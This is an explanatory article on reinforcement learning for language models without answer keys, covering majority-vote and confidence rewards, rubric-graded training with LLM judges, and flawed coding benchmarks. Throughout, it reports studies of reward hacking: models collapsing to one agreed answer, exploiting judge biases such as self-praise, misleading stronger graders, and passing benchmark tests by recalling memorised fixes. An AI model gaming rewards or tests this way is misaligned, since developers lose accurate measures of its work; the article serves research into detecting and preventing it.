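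Pupils can also ask for the help they need. Some children in Smit and colleagues' experiment asked for more help right after receiving some. In the training methods described so far, the developer or the algorithm decides when a hint comes and what it covers, and the model can't request one for the step it can't complete. Being able to seek help may be the main reason why telling a sixteen-year-old "you can figure it out" sometimes works. A pupil of that age can make up for missing teaching by looking up an explanation, asking a friend or starting with an easier exercise, whereas a model that trains in a closed environment with a fixed set of problems can't.

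But a model can practise far more than any pupil could. Someone who solved twenty problems on each of 200 school days for twelve years would make 48,000 attempts. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million in a single training run, more than a hundred times as many, with sixteen attempts at each question in a batch. Few pupils would try the same question sixteen times if all they got back was a mark for each attempt, but the policy gradient needs this repetition to separate useful steps from useless ones. "Try harder" may therefore work better for training a model than for teaching a sixteen-year-old, provided that some of the model's attempts succeed.

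## How far can a model get with no outside answers to check against?

DeepSeek could grade R1-Zero's attempts because people had supplied the answers and test cases. For many problems nobody has the answer, so researchers have tried computing the reward from the model's own output. This can work about as well as using correct answers for a few hundred training steps, but on large sets of problems the model's answers usually become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

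### AlphaZero had an exact standard

The best-known system that taught itself is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play and used no human games. Each game it played against itself ended with a score, set by the rules, of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Its neural network learned to predict that score from earlier positions and to prefer the moves favoured by a search through possible continuations. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of processors. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

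AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it had the rules of each game as a standard, and they determine every result exactly, however strange the play. They also specify which position follows each move, so the program could look ahead.

Self-play supplied an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who only played champions would lose every game and learn as little as GRPO does from eight failed attempts. When both sides use the same network, every game that isn't drawn has a winner and a loser, even if both play badly. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this a "perfect curriculum", because the opponent improves along with the learner. A language model working on a mathematics problem has no opponent, and often no rule that turns its answer into a win or a loss.

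### Who writes the tasks and who marks them

A model can write its own tasks and still have something outside it grade the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, treats the source of the reward and the source of the tasks as separate questions. It describes five levels of decreasing human involvement. At the first, people judge individual attempts. The second uses reusable graders built on human judgment, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and at the fourth, people no longer design the tasks. The fifth is an idealized loop in which the model, its tasks and its rewards develop together. Higher levels require less human work during training, but they don't necessarily make training more reliable.

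In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves programming tasks. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output each time. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks its answer. The model can set a question without knowing the answer because running the program reveals it.

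The proposer's reward is

1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

The formula gives the highest reward for tasks the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderately difficult ones. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model of that size scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 problems that people had collected. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 16.0% to 19.2%. Most of the Qwen model's gain was in mathematics, which it hadn't practised. As with random rewards, some of this gain may come from habits the model already had.

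Other systems use stricter checks. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) replaces unit tests with a formal verifier, because a solver can learn to exploit an imperfect test. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimization software to check the problems a model writes. SOAR also has a model write its own tasks, but measures progress on problems with known answers.

By contrast, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside check. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that attempts them. The Solver's most common answer to each problem counts as correct, and the Challenger gets the highest reward for problems where about half of the Solver's answers match that one. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks.

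Other methods reward confidence. An attempt scores well if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote, or had little uncertainty about what to write next. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement and confidence "intrinsic" rewards because they depend only on the model.

| Method | Source of the tasks | What decides the reward | Outside check |
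|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | games against itself | the rules of the game | yes |
| Absolute Zero | the model | running the program | yes |
| R-Zero | a second copy of the model | majority vote | no |
| Majority vote on existing problems | people | majority vote | no |
| Confidence rewards | people | the model's own probabilities | no |

### How a majority vote can reinforce an error

Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at the earlier counting problem give the right answer (533), 35% make the common mistake and give 467, and the rest give various other answers. In a large group, 533 wins the vote. GRPO then gives the attempts that reached 533 an advantage of +1.22 and all the others −0.82, as it would with an answer key.

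Now suppose 30% of attempts give the correct answer, 533, and 45% give 467. The vote goes to 467, so the attempts that gave 467 get +1.11 and the correct ones get −0.90, the same score a nonsense answer would get.

He and colleagues calculate how quickly this feedback strengthens the majority answer. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, with a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 45% probability would rise to 69%, 86%, and then 94%. Real updates also raise the odds, but by less.

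Average accuracy can still go up. If a training set contained equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, the model would start with 35% of its answers correct. Once it always gave the majority answer, it would be right on half the problems. A developer would see a gain of 15 points, although the model had lost the ability to solve the other half.

Small groups make the result less predictable. With eight attempts at the first problem, 467 would win about 44% of the votes by luck, counting ties as half. Even with 64 attempts, it would win about 32%. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show that such accidents near the start of training can settle the matter for good. When two answers lead and each answer's probability can change independently, the chance that the runner-up eventually wins is approximately

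Φ( −gap / (σ × √η) )

where the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, σ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, η is the size of each training step, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. Smaller steps help the initial leader, because no single vote moves the model far. In one simulation with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

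In a real model, the answers share weights, so changes to the less popular answers can also shift the balance between the leading answers. Hwang and colleagues corrected for this and predicted the winning answers fairly well on multiple-choice questions. In their longer runs, they counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%, and none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched answers.

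### Early gains and sudden collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on true answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME papers, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the researchers tested it on other competition problems.

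At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on all three sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched the peak reached with true answers, and with DAPO it reached about 75% of the final performance. Random rewards had also raised this model's scores, so the doubling alone doesn't show that the model learned much mathematics from the votes.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. The same collapse happened on MATH after more than two passes through the problems. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, because the model had learned to give answers that matched each other. For nearly every question, it wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer.

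If a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, it can earn the maximum reward by answering "12" to every question. Checking against the correct answers would immediately give it a low reward, because most of them aren't 12.

Confidence rewards fail in other ways. He and colleagues found that rewarding a model for the probability of its whole response made its responses very short, because each added token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 90%, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 35% and one of a hundred tokens has a probability of 0.003%. Rewarding low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

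### What delays the collapse

He and colleagues tested five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all five first raised accuracy and then lowered it. Even the most stable combination they tried of sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts collapsed after about 1,000 steps. R1-Zero, which had outside checks, trained for about ten times as many steps.

How long training stays stable depends heavily on the starting model. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with true answers, so He and colleagues suggest using a short training run without true answers to choose a base model.

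Training on fewer problems also helps prevent reward hacking. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable for all 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more led to reward hacking. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes this to the weights that problems share. An update that makes "12" more likely on one problem makes it slightly more likely on others, where it may then win more votes. With enough problems, these effects reinforce one another until the same answer wins on every problem. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction of change prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

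*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks updates to the tokens of the final answer, so the reward can change only the reasoning before it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this stops one answer from spreading to every problem. It doesn't correct a wrong majority answer, though, and the reasoning that led to 467 would still earn the reward.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways. They stopped training at the best score on a small labelled set, which needed answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems. They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which they identified without an answer key by picking those where the model's answers agreed most often. They also used the untrained model's majority votes as a fixed answer key. This was much more stable than updating the votes during training and worked about as well, which suggests that most of the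 useful information was in the model's first set of answers.

When a model also writes the problems, its labels can become less accurate during training. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. A Challenger that looks for problems the Solver is unsure about will find many that the majority vote gets wrong. Even so, improvement can continue past three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images and text without outside data, reports an average score of 50.7% before training, 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five.

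*Survive or Collapse* (2026) finds that strict filtering of the proposed tasks matters more than the choice of reward. With a strict filter, training remained stable even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without one, training failed under every reward. Training collapsed faster when only the proposer had access to true answers, because clean, consistent tasks made it easier for the solver to agree with itself on wrong answers.

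### What agreement can and can't correct

In the short term, the lack of true answers may hurt performance surprisingly little. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on past AIME problems with several rewards, including one of their own that scores only how the reasoning steps connect. The table gives the results with GRPO.

| Reward | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
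|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct answers | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| Majority vote | 42.9% | 71.1% |
| Low uncertainty | 44.6% | 71.5% |
| Structure of the reasoning | 45.8% | 72.2% |

Each of these rewards probably made the model use what it already knew more consistently, since rewards this different are unlikely to have taught it the same new mathematics. That was enough for a gain of about seven points. Rewards based on correct answers had little advantage here, but they can keep helping after this kind of gain runs out.

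Some wrong votes also do less damage than expected. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems where the majority was almost always wrong became more certain of its errors on those problems, yet improved on other competition problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a possible reason by looking at whole batches of problems. According to Hwang and colleagues' summary, inconsistent errors on different problems push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. Errors with something in common add up, as in Ding's account of the collapse.

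Voting rarely corrects a mistake on the problem the model is training on, though. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened its initial preference. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025, where its majority answers were nearly all wrong. Its agreement with itself approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero, so training on a small set of problems isn't always safe.

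As agreement grows, training is also more likely to eliminate correct minority answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO penalizes disagreement with the majority more heavily the rarer it is. When 95% of attempts agree, each of them gets an advantage of +0.23, while an attempt that disagrees gets −4.36, even if it is the only correct one. JURY-RL instead uses the vote to select a candidate answer and a formal proof to decide whether to reward it, which brings back the outside check.

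A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues had models grade their own attempts at Countdown, where finding a sum that reaches the target is hard but evaluating it is simple arithmetic. One small instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This only works if the model doesn't repeat its mistakes when it checks. Suppose a model is counting the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. If it regularly leaves out the step of adding back the multiples of 15, it may well approve the answer 467, and another thousand votes from the same model would only add support for the wrong answer. A short program that tests each number would return the correct answer, 533.

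## Can a goal stated only in words serve as the outcome?

A written goal can serve as an outside standard even without an answer key, if someone breaks it into criteria and another model grades each attempt against them. Models trained this way have improved at giving medical advice, answering science questions and following detailed instructions. But the grader's mistakes become part of what the model learns, and they do the most harm when a particular way of writing reliably causes them.

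### From a description to a reward

Suppose a patient asks whether she can stop taking a medicine that makes her dizzy. A developer can turn the goal "give her safe and useful advice" into a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of rubrics to educational measurement. Each criterion in the rubric should be explicit enough for a grader to check it separately from the others.

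Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, label every criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). They word the pitfalls so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. A rubric for the patient's question might look like this, with two possible answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping | 1.0 | yes | yes |
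| Names symptoms that need urgent care, such as fainting | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Asks which medicine she takes and at what dose | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Suggests standing up slowly | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids proposing a new dose | 0.9 | yes | yes |

A language model acting as judge reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

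Answer A scores 2.6/3.9, or 0.67, and answer B scores 3.2/3.9, or 0.82. From here on, training works as with any other outcome reward. If the rest of the group averages 0.75, GRPO makes the tokens of answer B more likely and those of answer A less likely.

Suppose answer A ends with "see a doctor if you feel worse", and the judge counts this as naming urgent symptoms. A's reward rises to 3.6/3.9, or 0.92, so training now favours A, which leaves out the warning about fainting.

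The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall grade from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, although adding up separate verdicts makes it easier to see why an answer got its score.

### How well training on rubrics works

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science questions. Larger models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini used them to grade the model's answers during training. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, the medical model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose training judge had graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, so part of the advantage may come from the model adapting to that judge's preferences.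 On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers, the science model's advantage was up to 7%.

A smaller experiment compared different sources of guidance for the judge, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing.

| What the training judge could consult | Test score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
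| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8 points, which is strong evidence that spelling out a goal helps. Writing the rubric with a reference answer added another 4 points. In the main experiment, using one generic list of criteria for every question, with items such as "the response is concise", worked less well than writing a separate rubric for each. A loosely stated goal therefore needs to be turned into specific requirements for each task, and those requirements are better when the writer has a good answer to consult.

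Gains can be much smaller. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complicated instructions, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The average score on 81 prompts not used in training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But the researchers also used those 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they generated new responses and had a different judge grade them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format.

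The score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two passes. Reward hacking would normally raise the training score, so it doesn't explain this decline. The training may simply have become unstable, but one run isn't enough to determine the cause.

Rubrics can also improve on exact answer checking when a task has both checkable and uncheckable parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reports training a model to answer questions about images, using three data sets. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, using rubrics raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with one data set, 76.4 to 78.1 with another, and 77.4 to 78.2 with the third.

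### Random grading errors and exploitable ones

Suppose a judge passes a bad answer with probability a and fails a good one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. A good answer then passes with probability 1 − b and a bad one with probability a, so the average difference between their rewards is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a grader passes a fraction a of bad answers and fails a fraction b of good ones, the difference between the pass rates of good and bad answers is 1 − a − b. With perfect grading, the difference is 1. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, good answers pass 90% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the difference is 0.7. Good answers still earn more on average, so training pushes in the right direction but needs more attempts. When about half the answers are good, it needs roughly 1/0.7², or about twice as many as with perfect grading, for the same precision. If a + b reaches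 1, good and bad answers earn the same on average, and above 1 the bad ones earn more.

Experiments support the optimistic part of this calculation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some of the same researchers randomly corrupted the results of programming tests. With up to 20% of the results wrong, the trained model finished within about one point of a model trained on correct results.

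The calculation assumes that the model can't influence when an error occurs. Suppose the judge that accepts "see a doctor if you feel worse" in place of a list of urgent symptoms passes proper lists 90% of the time and this phrase 98% of the time. If only one in fifty inadequate answers contains the phrase at first, it adds about two percentage points to the judge's false-pass rate. A developer who tests the judge before training will find it quite accurate. Yet the phrase gets a higher average reward than a proper list, so the highest-scoring policy is to use it and leave the symptoms out. As training makes the phrase more common, the false-pass rate climbs towards 98%.

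Collecting more attempts averages out random errors, but it makes this preference a clearer training signal. Plesner and colleagues compare judges to teaching assistants who mark 10% or 30% of the homework incorrectly. A student could learn from either assistant if the errors were random. But if the assistant read only the first page, the student would soon learn that only the first page had to be good.

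### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

In their September 2026 paper, Plesner and colleagues tested whether developers need expensive judges. They screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges. They then trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks for about 100 steps. Three leading models not used in training graded the results.

Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, was nearly as good a judge as any. With Gemma as the judge, the largest Qwen3 model scored on average only 0.01 lower than with the best judge in each comparison, and it achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which graded more carefully. An even cheaper choice of judge delivered 82% of the improvement on average but only 46% on the full medical test.

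However, a judge's accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would train a model. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 for agreement with the reference judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training with Gemma as judge worked well, but training the 8-billion-weight model with Qwen3 8B as judge made it worse. This could be because the type of error matters as well as the number, but Plesner and colleagues didn't investigate the cause and say they ran no dedicated test for exploitable biases.

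In June, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature in the answer. The four features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set format. Because they recorded the rubric score without the bonus, they could see when the model began to earn the bonus at the expense of quality.

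They tried each feature on medical conversations and instruction-following tasks. The table gives the step at which exploitation began and the final percentage score on a separate benchmark.

| Feature that earned a bonus | Medical: exploited from | Medical: final score | Instructions: exploited from | Instructions: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 42.8 | – | 31.7 |
| None | – | 47.4 | – | 33.3 |
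| Blessing phrases | step 68 | 43.2 | not exploited | not reported |
| Certain words | step 91 | 44.4 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| Set format | not exploited | not reported | step 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | step 460 | 36.1 | step 478 | 23.7 |

The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. In all six, it scored lower on the benchmark than the model trained without a bonus, and in four it scored lower than it had before training. Self-praise hurt performance the most, though it took the longest to spread.

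Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how often a feature appeared in good answers early in training. Certain words and blessing phrases were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise was much rarer in successful answers, so training for quality worked against it at first. A feature can spread early if it often accompanies success, like the "Hmm" that comes before a useful check.

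The two papers' findings are compatible. Plesner and colleagues show that several inexpensive judges can produce nearly the same improvement as expensive ones over a short run. Wang and colleagues show that a model can learn to exploit a judge with a large, easily triggered bias. In four of their six cases, the exploitation began after step 100, when the other team's training would have ended. This comparison is rough, since steps may not be equivalent in the two experiments.

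*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, reports longer training with ordinary judges and no planted bias. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was compared with the majority view of three leading models on medical answers from the untrained model. By that standard, 10.3% of its verdicts were false passes and 6.8% were false fails. If half the criteria were really met, the false-pass rate a would be about 0.21 and the false-fail rate b about 0.14, leaving a difference of 0.66 between the pass rates of good and bad answers. Random errors of that size would have slowed training without misdirecting it.

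But these errors were systematic. At each checkpoint, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so a run that stopped at step 100 would have missed the decline. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

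The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something that wasn't in the answer, or accepted an answer that only matched the general topic. The stronger judge made far fewer errors, but in almost the same proportions.

A developer can therefore save a lot of money with a cheap judge, as long as someone tests the trained model with other graders. A judge's accuracy on the untrained model's answers helps eliminate very poor judges, but it doesn't show how the judge will perform once training has pushed the model toward answers the judge scores too highly.

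### When the rubric leaves something out

Even perfect grading can't enforce a requirement missing from the rubric. In the same May experiments, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but the untrained model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the untrained model's answers were preferred on 78.4% of prompts, even though the strong judge had been used for training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

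Most rubric criteria test whether an answer contains something. Adding a paragraph can therefore earn points, and it won't lose any unless another criterion penalizes irrelevant or false statements. Under the patient's rubric, an answer could list every possible cause of dizziness, half of them wrong, and still get full marks.

Unnecessary criteria can also outweigh the important one. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is Canberra, graded on one criterion for correctness and two for style. With equal weights, a wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, and a correct answer that meets neither scores 1/3. Gunjal and colleagues' weights, 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for each optional style criterion, would fix this case by giving the correct answer 1.0 out of 1.6 points and the wrong one 0.6. But with four optional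 style criteria instead of two, the wrong answer would score higher again, by 1.2 points to 1.0.

### What the remedies achieve

One solution is to stop optional points from making up for a serious failure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, an answer gets no reward if it clearly fails an essential criterion. Answer A to the patient would then score 0 instead of 0.67. But if the judge wrongly accepted the answer's vague closing sentence, the score would jump from 0 to 0.92, so under this rule mistakes on essential criteria distort the score much more. The system therefore uses programs to check whatever it can. A language model extracts a value, such as a time or a number, from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two.

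Using several judges helps less than one might expect. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different judges and combinations of judges. The table shows the results on the English part of HealthBench.

| Training judge | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
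| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| Same average, ignoring disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Same weighting, ignoring disputed answers | 0.364 |

Simple averaging gave a result between those of the two judges. The gain came from ignoring the answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total for Gemini and DeepSeek. The algorithm gives these answers the group's average reward, so they don't affect training.

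The result is promising but depends heavily on the definition of strong disagreement. On a smaller test set, ignoring 5% of the answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273 and ignoring 14% to 0.251. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was too small to be statistically significant. Two judges also can't correct a preference they share, because they won't disagree about it.

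Length may be one such preference. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with GPT-OSS-120B as judge raised the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a simple length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, while the score rose slightly.

Another approach is to change the rubric during training, since its writers can't anticipate every bad habit. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues trained a model to write research reports this way. They derived new criteria by comparing the model's current attempts, and some of these criteria penalized bad habits that had begun to appear. They reported that their model, with 8 billion weights, did better than earlier open models and about as well as some commercial systems. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.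 Wang and colleagues think that such rubrics can reduce reward hacking, but point out that someone still has to detect it.

Yang and colleagues improve rubrics before training by testing whether each new criterion makes answers better. A model writes a strong answer that ignores the proposed criterion, then edits it to comply. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited version, the criterion is probably unnecessary. Recognising a bad answer seems much easier than predicting which criterion will produce one. In a related test, the researchers added a harmful criterion to good medical rubrics. A model that compared the text of the original and altered rubrics identified the better one 40% of the time, while one that compared answers written to fit them was right 91% of the time.

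Graders not used in training can show when to stop, though they can't remove an error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests reward hacking. In the May experiments, the weak judge's own score peaked at or very near the end of training, so a developer without other graders would have kept one of the last checkpoints, although the best one came much earlier.

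The May paper also describes a warning sign that requires no other grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of when quality peaked.

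Wang and colleagues had an AI agent look for reward hacking in the training records, without access to the judges or the planted bias. It detected all six cases and usually identified closely when they began, while simpler monitors missed three. However, a policy can also learn to fool graders it didn't train against. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against judges that could reason before grading gave answers that also misled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing test.

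### Measuring what happens instead of grading the answer

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose a different solution in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewarding an action based on somebody's opinion of it before its consequences are known. If raters can't recognise a good idea, a model trained on their ratings won't learn to produce it. Silver and Sutton would rather reward an AI agent for the measured results of its actions.

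In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the reward depends on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For someone learning Spanish, it could depend on exam results. A second network would choose and combine the measurements, and the user's feedback would adjust that network. For instance, it might begin by giving most weight to steps, then shift some of that weight to sleep if the user complained of exhaustion after a week. A little feedback could then guide a lot of learning, because the user would only have to correct the choice of measurements instead of grading every piece of advice.

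Rewarding a model based on measurements such as heart rate would remove some of the weaknesses of language-model judges. The model can't change a heart-rate reading by praising its own work, and a plausible training plan gets no reward if the user's fitness doesn't improve. The measurements would contain errors, but many would be random and would average out with enough data.

But an agent can also find ways to improve a measurement without achieving the goal. Regular exercise lowers a person's resting heart rate, but so do beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine. Sleeping pills can add hours of sleep, and shaking a phone can add steps to its count. The heart rate and sleep measurements are still accurate in these cases, but they no longer indicate better fitness. This is the same problem as the phrase that satisfies the medical judge, and more precise instruments wouldn't solve it.

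Silver and Sutton reply that the user's feedback would correct a badly chosen reward over time. This should work for problems the user notices, such as exhaustion or an unwanted prescription. It is less convincing when the harm is hidden or delayed, because the user will be pleased with the results in the meantime. An agent that ultimately depends on the user's approval also has an incentive to influence it, so results remain hard to judge.

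Practice would also be slow, because fitness isn't "grindable" in Patel's sense. One attempt might take three months, and nobody can return the person to their starting condition to try again. An agent could learn from thousands of users at once, but they would differ in age, health and determination, so the agent would need far more data to separate the effect of its advice from everything else in their lives.

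## Where do vague goals stop working in practice?

Rewarding measured results, as Silver and Sutton propose, helps only if the measurement matches the goal and the developer can repeat the task often enough. In 2026, OpenAI found tests that didn't match the goal even in programming, where goals are supposed to be exact. Many valuable jobs can be attempted only once under the same conditions. Open-ended research is harder still, because nobody can define success before the work is done.

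### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers have widely used to compare models. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems, then dropping those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

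OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that the task description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

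For example, one task is to get a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't named in the description, so a working program that uses a different name fails. In another, the description covers only one of three bugs that a programmer fixed together, but the tests check all three.

Some models passed such tests because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that parameter. All the leading models in the audit could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks.

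OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated screen had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. Besides the faults in the older set, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers reported such weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice as often as the agents did.

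Leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that check too little probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

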